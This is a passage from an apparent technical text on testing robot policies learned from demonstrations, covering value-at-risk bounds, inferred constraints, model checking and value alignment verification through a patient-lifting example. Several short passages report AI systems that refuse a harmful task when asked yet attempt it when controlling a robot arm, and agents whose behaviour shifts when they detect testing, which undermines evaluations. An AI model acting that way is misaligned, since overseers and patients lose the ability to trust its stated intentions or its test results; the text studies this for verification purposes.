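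Sometimes the carer needs to change the conditions of the demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert who performs the same task in different environments. They prove an upper bound on the loss of a policy trained on the inferred reward and used in a new environment. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other part comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce it.

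If a ward's bound stops falling while it is still above the limit, changing the bed height or the mannequin may help more than repeating the same lift.

Villin and colleagues also choose the next environment by how much they expect it to reveal. In a test with 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way worked as well as 100 collected by cycling through the mazes. This result came from a version without the warm-up phase that the proof requires, and the version with it was slower. Some of the chosen mazes had no route to any goal. The expert wandered at random in them, which showed that all the reachable cells were equally good.

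### Repairing the policy

Once staff are confident that the policy is at fault, the software can use the posterior to look for a better policy. Brown and Niekum's program tries changing the robot's action in one state at a time, recalculating the value-at-risk bound for each possible change. It keeps the change that lowers the bound most, then repeats the search until no single change lowers it.

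One example of policy repair uses a grid of red and white cells. The expert gives one demonstration, from one of two starting cells. It suggests that red is worse than white but not by how much. Under the most probable reward, red is only slightly worse, so the best policy for that reward may cut through red cells, while the repaired policy avoids them entirely.

An example with invented numbers shows why. From the other starting cell, the robot can take a shortcut over two white cells and a red one, or a detour over four white cells. Under reward A, white cells have a weight of −0.4 and red cells −0.6. Under reward B, the weights are −0.1 and −0.9. Reward A has a posterior probability of 80%, and there is no discounting.

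| Route | Return under A | Return under B | Average loss | 95% value at risk of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | −1.4 | −1.1 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Detour | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The shortcut is best under the more probable reward and has a slightly lower average loss. But if red is very bad, the shortcut's loss is 0.7, while the detour's loss is never more than 0.2.

Changing a policy in one state at a time can miss a better policy that requires two changes at once. A gentler lift might need the robot to slide its arm further under the patient and then raise it along a different path, and either change alone could make the lift worse. Searching all policies for the one with the lowest value at risk is impractical because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

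Brown and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* by using conditional value at risk instead. Their program finds the policy that maximises

λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance over the worst few per cent of rewards).

The setting λ ranges from 1, where only the average matters, to 0, where only the tail does. A linear program solves the problem exactly for a given sample of rewards, and this takes a few hundred seconds on a laptop for thousands of states. In one example, a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing is cheapest on average but occasionally very expensive. With λ = 1 the resulting policy never replaces parts, and with λ = 0 it always replaces them in the oldest machines. Intermediate settings reduce the tail risk substantially and lower average performance only a little.

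The result also depends on how one measures performance. If performance is the negative of the loss in the table, the detour scores higher for any λ below about 0.96. If it is the return, the shortcut scores higher even with λ = 0, because its worst return is −1.4 and the detour's is −1.6. In the paper's red and white grid, a policy that protected against low returns also took a shortcut through red, while one that protected against doing worse than the demonstrator avoided red. It makes sense for a ward that tests policy loss to repair the policy by the same measure. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

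Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across all rewards consistent with the expert. A reward is consistent if the expert's return under it is within a chosen margin of the best possible. Suppose the expert takes a route that earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a second route earns 90 under both. With a margin of 25, both rewards are consistent, and the planner takes the second route because its worst return is 90, compared with 70 for the expert's. The method does not require probabilities for the rewards.

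This approach makes a robot avoid anything the expert has not encountered. In a task where a cart balances a pole, Huang and colleagues placed a blue block on one side and a yellow block on the other. An expert who had seen only the blue block avoided it, and a robot trained on that expert's policy avoided both. When they added a second expert, who had moved past the yellow block without harm, the robot used more of the track on that side. For a lift, this caution is useful if the robot has a familiar alternative. But if every lift includes a position the carer never showed, the worst case may be so bad for all of them that it does little to help the robot choose.

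### Testing the repaired policy

A low bound is weaker evidence that a policy is safe if the software chose the policy for its low bound. On a 9 by 9 grid with four actions, changing the action in one state at a time produces 243 candidate policies. If all of them were actually over the limit and each had an independent 5% chance of passing because of sampling error, about 12 would pass. In practice the errors are not independent, because the program can evaluate all the candidates on the same sample of rewards, but choosing the lowest bound still favours candidates whose bounds are too low by chance.

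Researchers who improve policies from recorded rewards face the same problem. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) presents a method that limits the probability of returning a policy that performs below a chosen standard. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes the safeguard, which is to choose one candidate policy using a small part of the data and test it once on the rest.

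Trying again after a failed test raises the risk of a false pass. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's limit on the total error probability over k rounds from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the error probability per round. Ten rounds at 5% each could therefore bring the total to 50%. Keeping it at 5% would require 0.5% per round, which, with Brown and Niekum's 495 samples, moves the bound from the 478th smallest loss to the 483rd. The same correction applies when the software checks the bound after every demonstration.

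Drawing a fresh sample of rewards for the final test removes the advantage of lucky sampling, but it does not correct errors in the posterior. If the prior and the model of the carer were exactly right, the posterior would be valid for any policy, however the software found it. Real models contain errors, and a search for the lowest bound tends to find policies that benefit from them. For instance, if the carer made a mistake during one recording, the repaired policy may rely on the preference that the mistake seemed to reveal. Recordings not used in the repair can expose this, so the ward should keep some back, even though it has few.

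New recordings do not help if the repair and the test both leave out the same feature. In the earlier example of the patient with the sore shoulder, the software measures time and jolting but not pain. A robot that correctly lifts under the hips could fail because it is slow. The repair would then make it lift under the arms, which would bring the bound down to zero but hurt the patient. The repaired robot would pass on any number of new recordings, but a carer who watched it lift a mannequin might notice that it was gripping under the arms.

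*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also keeps the data for choosing a policy separate from the data for testing it. When its learned policy abstains, the existing policy makes the decision. On the ward, the existing policy has just failed its test, so the carer would have to decide.

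## Harms that must never happen, and inferring limits from demonstrations

A robot can have a very low policy loss and still drop a patient now and then, because the loss is an average over lifts. Suppose a carer cares only about pressure on the back and drops, with 0.01 of the weight on pressure and 0.99 on drops. Robot A is as gentle as possible but drops one patient in 1,000. Robot B presses harder but never drops anyone. (The numbers are invented, and there is no discounting.)

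| Robot | Pressure per lift | Drops per lift | Policy loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.006 |

Robot A has the lower loss, but on a ward with 20 lifts a day it would drop a patient about every 50 days. Robot B would have the lower loss only if pressure had less than about 0.17% of the weight, and then both losses would be below 0.001. Because the absolute weights add up to 1, a robot whose only fault is dropping people cannot have a loss higher than its drop rate. Even if it dropped every second patient, it would meet the limit of 0.5 that the ward used earlier.

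Value at risk doesn't help, because staff here know the carer's weights exactly. For Robot A it is 0.00099 at every level.

The ward needs a *constraint*, a limit that must hold whatever else the robot achieves, such as at most one drop in a million lifts. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that some constraints cannot be expressed as a reward. In an example adapted from the paper, a patient has two sore shoulders, and neither may take the load in more than half of the lifts. The carer picks a side at random each time. Any reward that makes this optimal must score both sides equally, so a robot that always loads the left shoulder has a policy loss of zero even though it breaks the constraint.

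### How bad is a fall?

Even when a reward can express a harm, the software must infer how bad that harm is. A competent carer avoids both disasters and minor discomforts, and beyond a certain point a worse outcome makes no visible difference to behaviour. With β = 1, a carer choosing between two actions picks one that is worse by 20 about once in 500 million decisions. The carer would pick an action that is worse by 200 even less often, but no realistic number of recordings could reveal the difference.

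Hanslope and Aitchison (2023, *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*) demonstrate the problem on a 4-by-6 grid with a cliff along one edge. Falling off ends the run with a very large penalty. They gave 10,000 simulated runs to an existing method that would find the true reward if it had unlimited data. The method located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling.

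People take more care when a disaster is possible. Hanslope and Aitchison therefore let the player choose a level of carefulness c along with each direction. The move goes in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and each extra level carries the same penalty. Since each level halves the risk of a slip, the level the player chooses shows how bad they think a fall would be. In a simplified case with one move, where each level has a penalty of 1 point and every slip leads over the cliff, choosing level 3 implies that the player considers a fall as bad as losing between 8 and 16 points, while choosing level 9 implies between 512 and 1,024 points.

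With 14 levels and 100 runs by a computed optimal player, the software correctly inferred how bad falling was. One of the researchers then played ten games, holding down an arrow key for longer to be more careful. The rewards inferred from these games were noisy, but again showed that falling was very bad.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The only human player knew what the experiment was meant to show. The comparison also changed both the inference method and the available actions, so the result may not be due entirely to carefulness. A carer on a ward doesn't enter a level of carefulness. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using speed as a substitute, but a carer may also slow down because they are tired.

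### Inferring what the carer rules out

Another approach is to infer what the carer treats as forbidden, without asking how bad it is. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the ordinary goal is known, such as finishing quickly. They look for the constraint that best explains why the expert doesn't simply pursue that goal. Under a constraint C, a permitted run has the probability

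P(run | C) = exp(R(run)) / Z(C),

where R(run) is its return and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted runs. Forbidden runs have a probability of zero. The returns of the demonstrations are fixed, so the only way to make them more probable is to reduce Z(C). The best constraint therefore rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

This approach can catch the factory robot that lifted a patient with a sore shoulder under the arms and passed because no feature measured pain. Suppose the known goal is to save time and there is also a hoist:

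| Lift | Time | No constraint | Arms forbidden | Arms and hoist forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under the arms | 1 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Under the hips | 2 | 24% | 73% | 100% |
| With the hoist | 3 | 9% | 27% | 0% |

The carer lifts under the hips ten times in a row. These recordings are more than 50,000 times as probable if lifts under the arms are forbidden than if they are allowed, so the software infers that constraint and the robot fails the safety check. The constraint applies to the action itself, so nobody has to measure pain.

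But forbidding the hoist as well makes the recordings even more probable, although there is nothing wrong with using a hoist. Unless something limits the number of constraints, the method forbids everything the carer didn't do. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the number of constraints. Somebody has to choose the size of that penalty and can't work it out from ten identical lifts.

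The software also can't infer a constraint against lifting under the arms if the carer does it even once in a hurry, because a constraint must fit every demonstration. An inferred constraint may also reflect the demonstrator's inability to do something. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never accelerates hard because its engine is too weak.

Demonstrations of several tasks can reduce the excessive caution. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, look for one constraint that explains the expert's behaviour across all the tasks. For example, the hoist is evidently allowed if the carer uses it to move the patient to the bath. But a carer who never lifts this patient under the arms in any task, even when it would save a lot of time, probably has a reason to avoid it.

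The main experiment used a simulated walking robot in a maze, with walls that it could pass through for a penalty. From demonstrations of one task, the software inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the experiment's ten tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints also failed. When the software learned from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the maze.

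Kim and colleagues also conclude that identifying the constraint exactly would require the expert to demonstrate as many different policies as there are combinations of state and action, with the constraint limiting the expert in each. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker guarantee: with enough tasks, the learned behaviour is nearly as safe as the expert's on average over new tasks of the same kind. An average guarantee is again not enough for a ward that wants to prevent rare disasters.

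### What a learned constraint represents

Even with perfect data, the learned constraint may differ from the one the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that this kind of inference recovers both the failures and all the states from which failure is inevitable. A driver who never hits a tree also never reaches a position and speed from which a crash is unavoidable. An algorithm therefore cannot tell from safe recordings whether the constraint is the tree alone or also includes the region in front of it where braking can no longer prevent a crash.

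In the experiment, simulated cars drove around a circular obstacle between about 200 pairs of starts and goals. The software learned a larger forbidden region for a clumsy car than for an agile one, as the theory predicts.

The constraint therefore depends on the demonstrator's abilities. If the robot can react faster than the carer, the constraint forbids positions from which the robot could recover, so a safe robot may fail the test. If the carer is faster, the constraint permits positions in which the carer could catch a slipping patient but the robot could not. A tester who follows the robot's whole run will see the fall, but a monitor that checks only the current position may raise the alarm too late. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different abilities and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid.

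Many methods also need examples of behaviour that may break the constraint, which a ward cannot collect from patients. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates such examples in software. The method uses safe demonstrations to learn how the system moves, then searches for small variations that would have earned a higher reward. Because the expert did not choose these variations, the method treats them as probably forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, this produced safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from a fixed dataset, and it needed less data. The method assumes that the expert knew about the higher-reward variation, but a carer who has never thought of a quicker way to lift a patient leaves the same recordings as one who avoids it because it is dangerous.

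### Mixtures of safe lifts

Lindner and colleagues don't need to know what the expert was trying to achieve in each demonstration, only that every demonstration was safe. They consider limits on a weighted sum of feature counts, written φ·μ ≤ ξ, where μ stands for the feature counts, φ for the weights and ξ for the threshold. If two demonstrated lifts meet such a limit, so does any mixture of them:

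φ·μ₁ ≤ ξ and φ·μ₂ ≤ ξ, so for any λ between 0 and 1,

φ·(λμ₁ + (1 − λ)μ₂) = λ(φ·μ₁) + (1 − λ)(φ·μ₂) ≤ λξ + (1 − λ)ξ = ξ.

The tester doesn't have to know the weights, the threshold or even how many limits there are. The same argument works for any number of demonstrations, and the set of all their mixtures is called the *convex safe set*.

To check a robot, the tester calculates its feature counts and looks for a weighted average of the demonstrations' counts that equals them, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. This is a linear program, so a computer can quickly find the weights or show that none exist. Suppose the carer has demonstrated a gentle lift with a pressure of 0.3 and a time of 4, and a quick lift with a pressure of 0.7 and a time of 2.

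| Robot | Pressure | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.5 | 3 | Safe |
| Q | 0.2 | 3 | Undecided |
| R | 0.8 | 1.5 | Unsafe, if the carer always chose the best permitted lift |

Robot P's counts are an equal mixture of the two lifts. Robot Q is gentler than either lift but is not a mixture, so the check doesn't pass it. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the set, there are limits that all the demonstrations meet and the policy breaks. For Q, such a limit might be a minimum pressure for keeping a firm hold. If staff know that no limit sets a minimum pressure or time, they can pass any robot whose counts are no higher than those of some mixture. Q then passes, because it takes as long as the equal mixture and presses less.

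Being outside the set therefore doesn't prove that a robot is dangerous, but sometimes there is stronger evidence. Robot R lies on the line from the gentle lift to the quick one, slightly past the quick one. If the carer's reward is also a weighted sum of these features, whatever made the carer prefer the quick lift on that occasion would have made R better still. So if the carer chose the best permitted lift and was not indifferent between the gentle and quick lifts, R must have been either forbidden or beyond the carer's abilities.

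The limits apply to averages, so Robot P could reach its pressure of 0.5 by pressing lightly on most patients and crushing a few. Making the disaster itself a feature fixes this. If the demonstrated lifts have a drop rate of zero, every mixture of them does too, so Robot A from the start of this section falls outside the set.

Establishing the carer's true counts is harder. After 300 lifts without a drop, staff can be 95% confident only that the carer's drop rate is below about 1%. For the general guarantee, a standard inequality requires about 18,000 recordings of each lift to keep any excess below 0.1 with 95% confidence. This figure assumes γ = 0.9, two demonstrated lifts and one limit whose cost is between 0 and 1 at each step. (Lindner and colleagues' published formula gives about 3,700 because their derivation omits a square.) Real lifts probably vary much less than the inequality's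 worst case.

In their experiments on grids and at a simulated road junction, policies from the convex safe set were consistently safe. Policies based on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes at the junction, but they did not keep to speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the goal. The convex set method was more cautious. Sometimes the program found no policy within the set, and the car just waited at the junction. Good results also took about 200 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on new tasks. When the same restriction is used as a test, it gives no verdict on many good robots. With eight features, the set has no volume until there are at least nine demonstrations, so with fewer than nine a real robot would almost never fall exactly within it.

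### Checking a written limit

When staff can name a disaster, they can write the limit down and check the robot's policy against it directly. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, do this with *probabilistic model checking*. A typical requirement is that the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps stays below 5%. The checker calculates this chance from the robot's policy and the transition probabilities:

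pₖ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) pₖ₋₁(s′), where the sum runs over every possible next state s′.

Here pₖ(s) is the chance of reaching an unsafe state from s within k steps. It is always 1 if s is unsafe, and p₀(s) is 0 for every other state. A 0.1% risk at each step, for example, compounds to 6.2% over 64 steps.

This check catches Robot A however gentle it is, as long as the model uses the right probability of a drop. Trials alone could hardly establish that probability, since it would take about three million lifts without a drop to be 95% confident that it is below one in a million.

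Zhou and Li also found that safe demonstrations can lead to a very unsafe policy. On an 8-by-8 grid where moves sometimes went astray, their expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. They gave Abbeel and Ng's method 10,000 of the expert's runs that had all reached the goal safely, and it produced a policy with an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell. The inferred reward was high at the goal but about the same in unsafe cells as in neighbouring ones, because the demonstrations contained no failures. A test using only this reward would have given the learned policy a loss of about zero. In two other simulated tasks, with 2,000 safe demonstrations each, the learned policies had a 49.1% and a 69.2% chance of breaking the safety rules.

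The recordings made the expert look safer than it was. A test would have the same problem if a hospital kept only the recordings of its good lifts for teaching.

To remedy this, Zhou and Li feed the failures that the checker finds back into the training. On the grid, this reduced the chance of entering an unsafe cell to 4.2%, below the limit of 5%. In a task where a cart balances a pole, a 5% limit cut the average time that the pole stayed up from 165 steps to 83. The safest policy let the pole fall after 8 steps. Similarly, a lifting robot is safest if it never lifts anybody, so staff also have to require that the patient reaches the wheelchair.

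Researchers can also collect examples of danger without hurting anyone. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, ask people to demonstrate nearly dangerous states. For instance, a person moves an arm towards a stationary robot holding a cup of coffee until it feels too close. The software learns a function that is positive in safe states and negative in nearly dangerous ones, and the robot chooses actions that keep the function positive. In a food-cutting task with a real robot and a knife, the method eliminated safety violations and improved task completion by 12.5%.

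A carer could tilt a mannequin until it is about to slip, and a tester could then count how often the factory policy reaches such positions in simulation. This test would cover only the dangers that the carer thinks to demonstrate.

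## Testing the robot with a few chosen questions

To calculate a policy loss, a tester needs the robot's whole policy and has to repeat the calculation for every new robot. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes a short test, more like a driving test. Once the tester knows the carer's reward, or has inferred it from demonstrations, software picks a small set of questions that the tester can put to any robot. Ward staff choosing among five lifting robots could use the same questions for all five. Each robot only passes or fails, so staff don't learn how bad a failing robot is.

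### Exact and approximate alignment

A robot with policy π is *ε-value aligned* with a human if

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε in every state s,

where both values use the human's reward. The robot is exactly aligned if ε = 0.

The limit applies in every state, so it is stricter than a limit on the policy loss, which is an average. Exact alignment rules out even the earlier robot that dropped one patient in 1,000. But a robot can also fail to meet the limit because of a state that no lift ever reaches.

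The tester wants to ask as few questions as possible, subject to limits on the chance that a misaligned robot passes and the chance that an aligned robot fails.

### From a reward to a list of inequalities

Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is *rational*, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal for some reward function R′, which can differ from the human's reward R. The robot is exactly aligned if every policy optimal for R′ is also optimal for R. The rewards R′ with this property form the *aligned reward set*.

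It would take a lot of computation to find all the optimal policies for each robot's reward. Brown and colleagues replace this with a list of inequalities that depend only on the human. Let μ(s, a) be the feature counts that result from taking action a in state s and then following the human's best policy. A robot with weights w′ is exactly aligned if

w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is best for the human there, and every action b that is not.

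In the first lifting example, the only choice is between the carer's lift and the factory lift. The carer's lift has 0.606 less pressure and 1.539 more transit, so the list has one entry:

−0.606 × (weight on pressure) + 1.539 × (weight on transit) > 0.

A robot with weights of −0.8 and −0.2 gets 0.177 and passes, even if the carer's own weights are −0.9 and −0.1. A robot that weights both equally gets −0.466 and fails.

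The strict sign matters because with "≥" instead of ">", the list would describe every reward that explains the carer's behaviour, including the all-zero reward, under which all actions are equally good. The same problem arises when about 0.72 of the weight is on pressure. The two lifts then tie, so a robot that maximises this reward could choose the factory lift.

Passing is sufficient for alignment but not necessary. Suppose the carer is equally happy for the robot to take the load on its left or right arm and dislikes only a rough lift. A robot that ranks left first, rough second and right last will always use its left arm, which suits the carer. It still fails, because the list requires it to rank both good lifts above the rough one.

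### Two questions about an island

Many of the inequalities follow from others, and a linear program can remove the redundant ones. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to cross an island to a goal. The human's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each dry cell and −50 for each water cell. Two questions about pairs of routes are enough to verify any rational robot there. The tester uses one to check that the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more dry cells, and the other to check that it prefers dry cells to water.

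In a simplified example with invented routes and no discounting, the tester first asks whether the robot prefers to go straight to the goal or cross two extra dry cells on the way. Both routes earn the goal's reward, so the right answer, going straight, implies that the weight on dry cells is negative. The tester then asks the robot to choose between a detour over three dry cells and a shortcut through one water cell. Choosing the detour implies that three times the dry weight is greater than the water weight.

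A robot with weights of −1 for dry cells and −4 for water passes, since −3 is greater than −4. It penalizes water far less than the human does but behaves the same way on this island. On an island where the detour takes five dry cells, the robot would go through the water and the human would not. A pass therefore applies only to the environment the tester used to build the questions.

### What the tester may ask for

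The number of questions depends on what the robot can report. Here k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

| The tester asks for | Questions needed | Can a pass prove exact alignment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward weights | 1 | Yes |
| The rewards of chosen states | At most k | Yes |
| The values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | Yes |
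| Preferences between two runs | Two on the island | Yes, with the right pairs |
| Actions in chosen states | No finite number is enough | No |

Rewards are enough because each one gives a linear equation in the weights. Values are also enough, since rewards can be computed from them: the reward of a state equals the value of an action there minus the discounted average value of the next state. With eight features and three possible next states, asking for values takes at most 32 questions.

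Preference questions need an option for ties. A robot that is indifferent to everything but must pick an answer passes the island test one time in four. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values. Individual models gave one of these two answers in 48% to 100% of cases, so either-or questions can hide a good deal of indifference.

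A robot controlled by a language model may act differently from how it says it would. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, had GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm and gave it instructions such as putting a knife in a toy basket. When Grover asked whether it would carry them out, the model declined all 15 times. When it was controlling the arm, it attempted all 15 and completed four.

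Not every model shows this gap. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on harmless-sounding instructions in hazardous scenes, and the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, while GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10% throughout. In Alt's set-up the model could speak to the operator or stop, whereas Grover's loop had an exit only for goals that could not be achieved. That may explain part of the difference. A tester should get the answers from the system that moves the arm, under the conditions it will work in.

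### Why actions alone prove nothing

With most ready-made robots, a tester can only observe their actions. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester knows nothing else about the policy. A robot that acts at random has some chance of choosing a best action every time. With two actions per state, it passes a ten-question test about once in 1,000 attempts. A robot that makes a serious mistake, on average, once in 1,000 visits to a critical state is harder to catch. It has a 90% chance of passing a test that puts it in that state 100 times.

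*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further difficulty. If an agent reacts to signs of testing, the same test results can fit agents that behave very differently afterwards.

The proof does not apply if the tester can read the probability of every action in every state. In a finite model, it is then enough to check that the robot gives zero probability to every action that is not best for the human.

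### Choosing which states to test

When only actions are available, the tester has to choose states in which a wrong action would be informative. One option is to use *critical states*, where the choice of action matters a great deal:

value of the best action − average value of all actions > t.

Suppose three actions have values of −1, −8 and −9 just before the lift. The average is −6, so the gap is 5. Once the patient is seated, the values might be −1, −1.1 and −1.2, with a gap of 0.1. A threshold t of 0.2 would select only the state before the lift. Doubling all rewards doubles the gaps, so the tester has to adjust t to the task.

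Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, but they used it to show people the states that the robot's own policy treated as critical. Their study had 60 participants and two simulated drivers that crashed about equally often, though one failed in some simple traffic situations. People who had seen ten critical states of each driver were significantly more likely to take control from the worse one. People who had instead watched a minute of driving or seen random states were not significantly more likely to do so.

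In an earlier study, 72 participants judged players of the video game Pong. Showing a wrong action clearly lowered their trust, but leaving out a critical state did not. This is a weakness because a robot that has never learned that a tilted trunk is dangerous won't list that state as critical, and a nurse may not notice the omission. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the robot in the human's critical states.

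They compare this with two other ways of choosing states. One removes the redundant inequalities and uses the states that produced the rest. The other borrows from machine teaching. Software finds the runs that would best teach a learner the human's reward, and the tester asks for the robot's action at each step of those runs.

| States tested | Number of questions | Misaligned robots that pass |
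| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical states | Most, and more on larger grids | Depends strongly on t |
| Steps of teaching runs | Intermediate | Almost none |
| States behind the inequalities | Fewest | Some |

These results come from random grid worlds, with 50 sampled rewards for the robots in each. Testing the states behind the inequalities lets some bad robots through because a right action doesn't prove that the inequality holds. The robot may take the same step as the human but plan to continue differently. None of the three methods fails an exactly aligned robot, since each accepts any action that is best for the human. For a ward, the teaching runs look like the best choice, because approving a bad robot is much worse than asking a few extra questions.

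### A test built from a person's preferences

A carer usually cannot write down a reward function. Brown and colleagues therefore used software that asked a human, in each question, to choose the better of two short drives in a driving simulator. The software inferred a distribution over reward functions from the answers. It then dropped duplicate questions, questions whose drives differed by less than ε in estimated value, and questions that others made redundant. The remaining questions form the test, and a robot passes if it answers all of them as the human did.

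With a simulated human, the best tests classified every candidate correctly. One of these tests had only six questions, selected from 100. Collecting more than 50 answers from the human improved accuracy very little.

However, the experiment counted a candidate as "aligned" if its reward matched the simulated human's answers to all the sufficiently clear-cut questions in a pool of more than 1,000. It is impressive that six questions predicted the answers to many others, but the experiment did not check how the candidates would drive.

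In a pilot study with real preferences, the highest accuracy was 72%. The researchers aimed for a balanced set of candidates, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They supplied the preferences themselves and labelled a candidate aligned if one drive planned with its reward looked reasonable to them. They acknowledge that this labelling is unjustified, because it ignores states that a reasonable drive seldom reaches. The 72% is also the highest result over many values of ε, so a tester who had to choose ε in advance would probably do worse.

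Some good robots fail such a test because the human's questions often compare two bad drives, and a robot that would never take either may still rank them wrongly. Raising ε removes some of these questions, but beyond a certain point it lets too many bad robots pass.

Roboticists have not settled on a method for testing a robot with a few chosen questions. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, describes verification as an active area of research and checked mobile robots by other means, such as their distance from a human's path and ratings from participants.

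### Two environments for every task

Passing on one island is little evidence that a robot would pass on the next, but Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can cover all tasks with the same states and human reward. They rescale rewards so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1. In every other state, the robot can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst.

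Suppose the human's rescaled reward for a state is 0.7, ε is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The margin is ε(1 − γ)/2 = 0.05. The robot should stay in the environment where p is 0.65 and gamble in the one where p is 0.75. A rational robot that does both must have a rescaled reward between 0.65 and 0.75 for that state. If this holds in every state, the robot's loss is at most 1 in any task with that discount factor.

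The test takes "two queries" only because a whole policy counts as one query. With 100 states, the tester needs 98 answers in each environment. The theorem is also stated for all discount factors, but the margin shrinks as γ approaches 1. A robot that passed with a margin of 0.05 could lose up to 10 units in a task with γ = 0.99, so the tester has to set the highest γ in advance.

The all-zero reward is a problem for this test too. A robot that values all states equally may pass by happening to stay in one environment and gamble in the other, although it could do anything in a real task. The proof doesn't cover this case because it rescales the reward, which means dividing by zero when the reward is constant.

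On a ward, the gamble would end with either a safely seated patient or the worst outcome in the model, such as a fall. Testers could set up this gamble only in a simulator, and the robot would have to work out a new plan for each set of odds.

### A robot that optimises nothing

A factory controller may not plan. An engineer might have written a fixed movement for each situation without deriving it from a reward. One can still call such a robot rational, because every policy is optimal for the all-zero reward, but then assuming rationality doesn't rule out any policy.

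The guarantee depends on a link between the robot's answers and its behaviour elsewhere. If one set of weights determines all its actions, a few answers can rule out every set that would lead to a bad lift. But if its movements are stored separately in a table, one entry gives no information about the others. If a typing error has spoiled one entry in a table of 100 states, and each entry is equally likely to be the wrong one, a test of six states misses the error 94% of the time.

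A tester can sometimes check whether a machine optimises anything. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat to detect radars that do. The theorem applies to a buyer or machine that divides a limited budget among several goods. If it picks bundle A when it could afford B, and later picks B when A is cheaper, no utility that rises with every quantity explains both choices. Afriat proved that the choices fit some such utility exactly when they contain no cycle of this kind. Utility is required to rise because a constant utility would explain any choices. However, the theorem does not directly apply to a lift, which is not a purchase under a budget, and a machine whose choices have been consistent so far may still make an inconsistent one next.

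A tester can more directly check a *linear controller*, which multiplies the measured state by a fixed matrix. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) describes a convex program that searches for a quadratic cost function under which the controller is optimal. If the program has no solution, no such cost function exists. Even if it has a solution, the cost function need not be unique, so the tester still can't infer the controller's purpose from it.

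*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score for how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. A mouse that can go left or right and always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69. One that runs towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so a high score is not evidence that the goal is good.

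Modern learned systems may not satisfy the premise either. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, inferred state values from a language model's moves in a grid world. When the model reasoned before moving, these values predicted 45% of its actions in new states, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it. The 45% figure may be low partly because the inferred values had a simple form, but it gives a tester little reason to assume that a few answers determine the rest.

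For a hand-coded controller, the tester can avoid relying on the premise by checking every state. If the controller always gives the same action in the same state, one look-up per state is enough to determine exact alignment, so a 9 by 9 grid takes 81 look-ups. A real lift has far too many states for that, so Brown and Niekum's bound on the policy loss is the better tool there. It evaluates the controller's behaviour in the model of the task and doesn't require the controller to have a goal.

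## Applying the test to images and larger tasks

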